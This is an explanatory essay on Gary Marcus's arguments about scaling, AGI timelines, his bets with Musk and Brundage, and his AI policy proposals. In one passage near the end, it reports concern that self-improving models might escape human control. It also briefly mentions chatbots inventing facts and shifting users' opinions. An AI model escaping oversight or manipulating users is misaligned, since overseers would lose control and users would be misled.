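# Gary Marcus on scaling, AGI timelines and AI risk

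## What did Marcus claim about scaling, and what would it imply about when AGI arrives?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and has written several books on the mind and on artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known argument is that AI companies will not reach human-level intelligence just by making their current systems bigger.

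Most of those systems are large language models (LLMs), the basis of products such as GPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct prediction more likely. Developers can improve an LLM by changing its design or by pure scaling, which means keeping the same design and adding only data, computing power ("compute") and parameters.

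Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI about as flexible and capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, which affects any forecast. In a 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten abilities worth 10% each. The paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with zero for both on storing new long-term memories. Under either definition, a system could beat experts at mathematics and still not be AGI because it forgets what it learned last week or is unreliable.

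Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, symbols or programs. A symbolic rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and Marcus has argued since the 1990s that they perform badly on cases unlike those examples.

### Scaling laws

The case for pure scaling leans heavily on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, which is a penalty for poor prediction. A model that gives the right next piece of text a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69 on that piece; at 10% the loss is about 2.3. The researchers averaged this over many pieces. When they divided the compute well between model size and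 data, the loss L fell with the compute C along a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Three successive tenfold increases would take a loss of 3.0 to about 2.67, 2.38 and then 2.12. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they added that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

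A model's loss is an average over all text, so nobody can tell from it whether the model can do arithmetic or follow the plot of a film. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that larger models have and small ones lack, so researchers cannot predict them by extrapolating from small models' results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as the loss fell. On the rest, it got worse, fluctuated, jumped or showed no trend.

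This supports Marcus less than it may seem to. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss end up with the same capabilities, even where those capabilities are hard to predict. So lower loss does bring abilities, but neither advocates nor critics of scaling can infer from the loss curve whether those will include general intelligence.

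### The 2022 essay

In March 2022, Marcus made his case to a wide audience in the Nautilus magazine essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. He began with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who had advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Marcus wrote that six years later, AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

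He then listed failures of deep learning. A Tesla in its "Full Self Driving" mode did not recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the road. An image classifier mistook an apple for an iPod because it had a piece of paper reading "iPod" stuck to it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, then perhaps the best-known LLM, a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. Marcus attributed such failures to deep learning's reliance on recognising patterns, which works well close to its training examples and badly on outliers. He considered that good enough for sorting holiday photos, but not for tasks where one error can kill.

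Marcus illustrates this with an experiment from 1998, which he retold in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He trained a small network to repeat back binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. The network learned those and correctly repeated even numbers it had not seen. A person sees at once that the rule is to repeat the number, but the network, given 1111, typically answered 1110. The last digit had always been 0 in training, and adding more even numbers would not have changed that.

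A modern LLM may not be in the same position, since its training data cover so much of what people have written that far less lies outside. Marcus's answer, in the letter to Musk, is that the world keeps producing a long tail of rare events, each with little data behind it, and that people handle them by reasoning with incomplete information.

Marcus raised three doubts about the scaling laws themselves, some bolder than others. He wrote that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so better scores on prediction need not mean progress in comprehension. He also pointed out that scaling laws are observations and could stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably had. Few would dispute this, and Kaplan and colleagues had conceded as much. His boldest doubt, which he hedged with "may" and "perhaps", was that the limits of scaling might already be close. He cited work from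 DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

One model's failures are poor evidence of what its successor will be unable to do. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that GPT-3 could do most of what Marcus had listed as beyond GPT-2, and that GPT-4 then solved most of his 15 problems for GPT-3. Marcus replied in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that particular examples had never been the point. He granted "obvious and immense progress" and said he would slightly soften the title of his earlier essay, but maintained that the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence. This defence has some force, because a kind of mistake can persist after developers have fixed every known instance of it, but it also makes his claim much harder to test.

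The last part of the essay was a case for hybrids. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play a dungeon game that generates a new dungeon each time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus took this as a sign that memorised patterns fail where the situation is always new. He gave four reasons for combining the two traditions:

- Much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and relearning all of it from scratch is wasteful.
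- Deep learning struggles even with arithmetic.
- Symbols are better for step-by-step reasoning, for relations between parts and wholes, and for formal checks of safety.
- Neural networks are black boxes, whereas explicit symbols are open to inspection.

He counted two of DeepMind's successes, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure system AlphaFold2, as hybrids already. The essay gives no date for AGI but uses phrases such as "a long way." Near the end, he expressed some optimism that hybrids were gaining ground.

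### Three claims in one slogan

"Hitting a wall" can stand for at least three different claims:

- Pure scaling will not reach AGI.
- The returns to scaling are diminishing.
- AGI is far off.

The three claims are about a method, a rate and a date, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Marcus has consistently argued that scaling would not lead to AGI. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview for Communications of the ACM, that the 2022 essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in Fortune, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed. By then companies had begun to scale test-time compute, which means letting a model spend longer reasoning before it answers. Marcus expected this to help for a while in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate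 large amounts of verified training data, but doubted that it would carry over to the open-ended world. This doubt goes beyond his claim about pure scaling and needs separate evidence.

He also says that returns are diminishing. In 2022 he qualified this with "perhaps", but in Fortune he wrote without qualification that adding compute and data no longer brought the massive returns it once had. He told Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay, although Kaplan and colleagues had used it in 2020. Diminishing returns in loss are hardly controversial, since they follow from the power law, but people still dispute whether returns in usefulness are diminishing.

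*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses simple arithmetic to show that a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a test of short questions can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

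Real models do not keep a constant accuracy, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave models a list of words with number values and told them at each turn which value to add to a running total, so the task required no knowledge or planning. Larger models kept the total correctly for many more turns. But models made more mistakes once they could see their earlier ones, a problem that was fixed by reasoning before answering and not by greater size. That finding partly supports Marcus. The growth in task length is harder to reconcile with his view, because it means that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete.

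Marcus is much less settled on when AGI will arrive. He told Hoffmann that someone would eventually have a better idea, and that it "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". In Fortune he called AGI increasingly unlikely "at least in the near term". The headline of Marcus (2025), *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, goes on to say that LLMs are not the royal road to AGI, combining his claims about timing and method. He put the remaining breakthroughs at least a decade away at a 2026 software conference, according to the organiser's summary, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026). Yet in a post on X on 27 May 2026 he wrote that AGI might be achievable "possibly in the next decade" if the field turned to what it had neglected, which is a different forecast even with that condition.

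### From "scaling is not enough" to "AGI is far off"

Written out, the argument for a long wait looks like this:

1. Pure scaling will not produce AGI.
2. So AGI needs ingredients other than scale.
3. Finding those ingredients and getting them to work together will take a long time.
4. So AGI is far off.

The first two lines contain nothing about time. Someone can accept everything in the Nautilus essay and still expect AGI in three years, as long as they think the missing parts will come quickly.

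Marcus does defend the third line. In *The Next Decade in AI* he named four things the field needed: hybrid architectures, large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and "cognitive models", which he now calls world models. These are internal representations of the things in a situation and how they change, like the one a person uses to remember where they left the dry cleaning. Zuckerman (2025), in *Govern or be governed*, reports him arguing on stage that AGI is many years away because building such models is much harder than feeding data to an LLM. In the letter to Musk he added that seven years might well be too short to invent the tools, move them from laboratory to production and integrate techniques that nobody had fully combined before. He also thought engineers had no good method for building complex cognitive systems, in which repairing one fault often creates another.

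Marcus attributes the delay to neglect as well as difficulty. He told Hoffmann that venture capitalists would fund only LLMs, and in the May 2026 post he blamed "an excess commitment to pure scaling" for slow progress on everything else. He conceded in the same post that if the field had done everything he suggested in 2020, it "might actually have reached AGI by now". If six years of effort might have been enough, then much of the wait comes from where the money went, which can change quickly. The delay so far would then be a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

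Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues against the third line and names Marcus. It grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. It then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years will probably last about n more. The transformer is nine years old, so the middle estimate for its successor is nine more years. The rule also implies a one-in-four chance that the successor arrives within a third of that time, or three years. For a breakthrough as large as deep learning itself, which the post dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a one-in-four chance within about five years. A new idea would not have to wait for hardware, because the companies already own the compute to scale it up.

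The rule is crude, and it counts one breakthrough where Marcus counts several. If three ingredients each had an independent one-in-four chance of arriving within three years, the probability of all three arriving in time would be under 2%. But the chances are not independent, because the same companies can pursue all three at once and progress on one may help with another. The post's argument supports only the modest conclusion that needing a new idea does not by itself justify confidence in a long wait.

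Marcus's own account of 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, as neurosymbolic. Leaked source code showed an LLM working alongside a conventional program, with 486 if-then branch points in one central file. He called this a vindication and said the first of his four steps had happened.

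It may be one, but it weakens the link to a late arrival of AGI. Suppose a company adds dependable reasoning and a good world model to an LLM in 2028, and the result matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities. Marcus would have been right that pure scaling could not do it, but anyone who had expected a long wait because of his claim would have been badly wrong.

What Marcus's claim implies about when AGI arrives also depends on how broadly "hybrid" is defined. If an LLM with conventional code around it qualifies, then leading companies have already moved beyond pure scaling, and the limits of pure scaling are no longer a guide to what those companies will achieve. Marcus can answer that hybrid architecture was only ever his starting point, and that knowledge, reasoning and world models are still missing. The case for a late AGI then depends on those three remaining missing. In September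 2026, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he wrote that OpenAI's new model explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work. He added that nobody outside the company yet knew how robust that ability is, and called this the key question.

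## How have his forecasts about AGI fared?

Marcus's estimates of when AGI will arrive have ranged from tomorrow to more than a decade away, which makes them impossible to score. But he has also made forecasts with dates and tests. In most of them, he predicts that AI will not be able to do a specific thing by a given year.

### The offer to Musk and the yearly predictions

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and, drawing on work with Ernest Davis, named five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029:

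- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

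Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage them, since three separate programs would not be general. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake and others joined, bringing the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk had not answered a week after the offer. In the same letter Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car that could drive itself anywhere in 2022 or 2023, and he was right.

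Marcus also publishes predictions for each year. By his own count, 16 of the 17 he made with high confidence for 2025 came true. He predicted that AGI would not arrive, that GPT-5 would be underwhelming and still make things up, and that AI agents (models that take actions, such as running code) would be unreliable. Sixteen out of 17 is a good score, but he graded the predictions himself, and "underwhelming" is open to interpretation. The clearest prediction, that AGI would not arrive in 2025, is one most forecasters would have got right. A forecaster can also be right about almost everything on a list of things that will not happen and still badly misjudge how much will happen.

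Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. For 2026, he also expected household robots to remain mostly demonstrations, work on world models and neurosymbolic AI to grow, and AI to become an issue in the US midterm elections for the first time. He was right about the elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published by the law firm WilmerHale in November 2026, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on AI. He had also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but in November 2026, as AI shares fell sharply, he admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

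Whether Marcus's prediction of "no AGI in 2026" has held depends on how AGI is defined. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia considered AGI already achieved by a modest definition: an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. By Marcus's definition, which requires human reliability, the prediction has held so far, since even the best agents fail more than half of the freelance projects researchers test them on.

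### The bet with Miles Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus did find someone to bet against, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on a list of ten tasks. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

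The odds look like a sign of Marcus's doubt, but they say very little about it. If p is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Brundage should accept only if he puts the probability above that, and Marcus should accept at anything below it. A person who thought AI had an 85% chance of passing would still do well to take Marcus's side. The two men later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also pledged to donate their money whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charities. This leaves the break-even point where it was, because Brundage is now risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000.

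In January 2025, 54 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage.

The judges will not rule until the deadline has passed, so most of the entries below are estimates from what models can do elsewhere.

| Task | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Plausible; the ban on inventions is the hard part |
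| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Likely |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious fabrications | Plausible, but depends on reliability |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Unclear; success in mathematics is little guide |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible, since software can look up each case |
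| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Doubtful; agents finish very long tasks, but not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable; the nearest candidates are in mathematics |
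| Convert written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably met |

If the judges ruled today, Marcus would probably win. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so even if AI does everything else on the list, it must still produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery for him to win. Most well-educated adults could produce none of these. Marcus could therefore win even if AI already matched such an adult, which is the definition of AGI he co-signed in 2025. Failure to complete eight tasks would be only weak evidence against AGI, although both men agreed that success would be strong evidence for it.

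The last task shows how quickly AI can come to meet one of these tests. A published proof skips steps that an expert can fill in and relies on results from other papers. In Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, someone must write out the whole chain of reasoning down to the axioms or to results already in Lean's library, Mathlib. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Davis narrowed the test. The AI must now convert all of 20 papers from different areas, whose proofs rely on material already in such libraries or within a limited amount of extra reading.

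In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents worked from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next. The only human help with the mathematics was occasional instructions from one researcher about what to prioritise. Kevin Buzzard, who in 2024 began leading a multi-year human effort to do the same, called the result extraordinary.

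The test requires 20 proofs, not one, and nobody has published a run of it on its exact terms. But Fermat's Last Theorem is harder than the narrowed terms require, because so much of the mathematics behind it was missing from Mathlib. AI seems likely to complete the task by the end of 2027. Marcus had listed this test last in his letter to Musk, which ordered the tests from the easiest for most people to the one needing the most expertise.

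### Do later models fix every failure he lists?

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that newer GPT models kept managing tasks Marcus had listed as beyond older ones, and that Marcus responded to each improved model with a new failure. Alexander tried Marcus's old prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander concluded that none of the examples had shown Marcus to be right about intelligence, but he did not conclude that Marcus was wrong.

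In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that many of the examples no longer worked, but gave an early version of his defence that particular examples were never the point. He argued that the models still had no internal model of the world, so anyone who tried could still break them. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he would have missed any that the new one had started getting wrong.

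The flaw matters more than it may seem because these models choose their words partly at random. If a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, it will get about half of its failed questions right on a second try, without having improved. When Davis looked at the full set of questions, he found a much smaller gain than Alexander had, along with some backsliding. Marcus still agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly.

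Marcus then offered to bet that, given free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same result, but he disputed that the failures would stop shrinking before models reached human level. He pointed out that GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better, and that the brain had, at a rough guess, 1,000 times as many as GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, but only a 40% chance that AGI would need no further change of paradigm. Marcus answered "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, so the two were closer on that question than the tone of their exchange suggests.

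Settling this requires a set of tasks chosen in advance and a count of how often each new model succeeds at them. A collection of failures is not enough, since both men expected some. Researchers now have several such sets, and the results count against slow forecasts.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other people's forecasts

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a particular function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it, which confirmed every step by the next day.

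Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might be made to solve the problem. Marcus gave no date, so this was not strictly a failed forecast, but it suggests that he did not expect the solution that came 26 months later.

Many others also thought a solution was further off. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, would be solved by the end of the year.

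This is part of a wider pattern of underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also expected less progress than occurred.

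Marcus is also not unusual in expecting a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, so the dates are not directly comparable with his, but Marcus's "possibly in the next decade" is not extreme beside them. The survey may offer him only limited support, because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the year's biggest results, and Todd found superforecasters to be among the people furthest behind.

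### His reply, and how well it holds up

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were reading too much into it. He wrote that Claude could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided it for months. Alpöge and Claude had also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people had built over years. Lean is a symbolic system, the kind of tool Marcus has long said neural networks need. He added that computers can verify answers in mathematics, which is rarely possible in biology, business or robotics. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

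Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports only part of this. Alpöge chose the line of attack. He saw that two ideas from a much simpler setting, one of them already new and shocking, might combine, and he found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a step that he expected to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. Marcus is right that a person mattered a great deal, but "brute force" is a poor description of Claude's part, because Claude contributed ideas as well as labour.

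Other results needed less guidance. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related problem about the primes after people asked it to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic called the result an unintended by-product, and according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, people had offered Claude little more than encouragement. It was a much smaller achievement, but it suggests that easier problems increasingly don't need the human guidance that the hardest ones still do.

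Marcus has a stronger case with Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both of that year's rival projects on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, another Millennium problem. Lean applies fixed logical rules and rejects invalid steps, however persuasive they seem, so a model can try thousands of arguments and keep only the valid ones. The Fermat project also depended on ordinary software to record what the agents had done. Using these tools is not pure scaling. But Lean does not come up with the proof, and it is not a missing invention, since it was already available to Anthropic and OpenAI.

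The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat proof as general-purpose. The main question is whether such models are also improving at work that no program can check. Williams takes seriously the possibility that they will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the evaluation group METR, mostly covers tasks whose results can be checked. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates that the time horizon currently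 doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

Marcus has always complained that AI models can't be trusted, and a 50% success rate is far from trustworthy. Under the simplifying assumption that a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, one that completes 27-hour tasks half the time will complete 99% of tasks only when they take about 23 minutes or less. Under the same assumption, though, the task length it can handle at 99% reliability doubles whenever the length it can handle at 50% does.

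The Remote Labor Index is a better test of his point about checkable fields. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, which is a matter of judgement rather than proof. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

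An agent that fails 59% of ordinary projects is not AGI by Marcus's definition, so his forecast for 2026 looks likely to hold. His reply also supports the claim that pure scaling will not produce AGI, since the year's most impressive proofs came from models working with symbolic tools. It gives much less support to the idea that AGI is a decade away. That would require progress to stay slow on tasks where a computer cannot check the answer, but the success rate on these projects rose quickly, from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

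## Why does he call AI dangerous if AGI is not near, and what has he asked governments to do?

Marcus thinks AI can do serious harm long before anyone builds AGI. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that much of the literature treated the risk from AI as the risk from AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In the near term he worried more about what he called "mediocre AI", unreliable systems such as GPT-4 that huge numbers of people use and that have growing access to the world.

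Marcus argues that the damage someone can do depends less on their intelligence than on their power, which often comes down to access. People of ordinary ability have caused all kinds of trouble through history, and a single fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. LLMs make things up, he says, and nobody has much control over them. This mattered little while only researchers used them, but by 2023 companies were offering them to the public and connecting them to other software. One start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate practically any program. He concludes that an unreliable system with many users and wide access can do serious harm without being AGI.

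Marcus expected much of the harm to come from people misusing the models. He cited a new report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on how criminals could use LLMs to write more convincing fraudulent messages, imitate particular people and spread propaganda. He also warned that LLM-assisted terrorism, perhaps alongside mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He said many people could die even if humanity survived, though nobody knew how likely this was. He did not explain how better propaganda would lead to nuclear war.

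The argument also conflates harms caused by a model's unreliability with harms caused by its abilities. A patient who follows invented medical advice suffers because the model is unreliable. But a fraudster benefits from the model's ability to write fluently, and a terrorist who wanted technical help would be worse off with a model that makes things up. The most lethal outcomes on Marcus's list therefore seem to require AI that is better than mediocre, at least at some things.

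### The pause letter

In the same month Marcus signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would agree on safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The pause would not affect most AI research or products already on the market. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability when AI causes harm. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning with whom Marcus had a heated public debate in 2019.

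The letter asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but Marcus thought that LLMs had little to do with any such minds. A colleague asked him whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed and that he still considered LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. But he said existing systems already posed risks that society was unprepared for, and he saw them as a dress rehearsal for future ones that might be harder to control. In *The Open Letter Controversy* he added that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. He also accepted the criticism that the letter contained hype.

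This explains why he signed but does not answer his colleague, since most people would read the letter and not his reasons for signing it. Others who shared his concerns did not sign. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work the letter cites, told Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) that she agreed with some of the proposed policies but considered the framing "unhinged AI hype". Murray, writing for the University of California, Irvine, quotes a language-model researcher who saw the real danger in models just intelligent enough for companies to deploy widely, yet less reliable than they seem. That is almost exactly what Marcus calls mediocre AI, but the researcher declined to sign because the letter focused on other dangers.

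The letter's main request did not fit Marcus's argument either. A pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on sale, with all its faults and a growing number of connections to other software. Marcus came close to conceding this two months later, when he told senators that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on releasing systems to something like 100 million people before outsiders had reviewed their safety. He agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems and push for more work on trustworthy AI.

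No laboratory paused. Six months later the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that a British summit on AI safety was now the best hope of slowing down. After a year the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the pause had not happened, but claimed that efforts to address AI's risks had gained unprecedented momentum. Anthropic raised the idea again in June 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), which opposes a pause, Anthropic was concerned that models able to improve themselves might escape human control. Marcus wrote in 2023 that he did not see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility.

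### The Senate hearing

Marcus had moved into policy shortly before the letter. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus was alarmed that Sydney stayed on the market, because Microsoft had withdrawn its earlier chatbot Tay, and Meta its model Galactica, after they caused problems. He told this story to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) reproduces the hearing in full.

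The other witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. By Marcus's account, Altman had attacked and ridiculed him in 2022 over the "wall" essay.

Marcus told the senators that AI would produce persuasive lies on a scale humanity had never seen. Outsiders would use them to influence elections, and insiders to manipulate markets. Chatbots might also shift people's opinions without their noticing, in ways that depended on training data the companies kept secret. As an example of harm caused by error, he said one chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Marcus argued that the more often this happens, the easier it is for anyone to deny genuine evidence. A lawyer had told him that defendants were already trying this. He also warned about medical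 and psychiatric advice from systems that make things up.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. Marcus proposed three:

- a safety review before any wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines
- an agency that monitors products after release and has the power to recall them
- public funding for research on making AI trustworthy, and not only bigger

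A month later he added detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large release would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. A small release for research might need only a simple registration. Marcus also wanted licences and watermarks so that investigators could trace harm to its source. He called for audits after release, disclosure of training data, and liability for companies whose tools others use to mass-produce misinformation or commit cybercrime. A global agency would coordinate policy between countries. He had told the senators that the companies might welcome one, because they would not want to train separate models to meet 190 sets of national rules.

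Altman agreed with a surprising amount of this, including the need for independent audits, some form of international coordination and a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, mainly through existing authorities.

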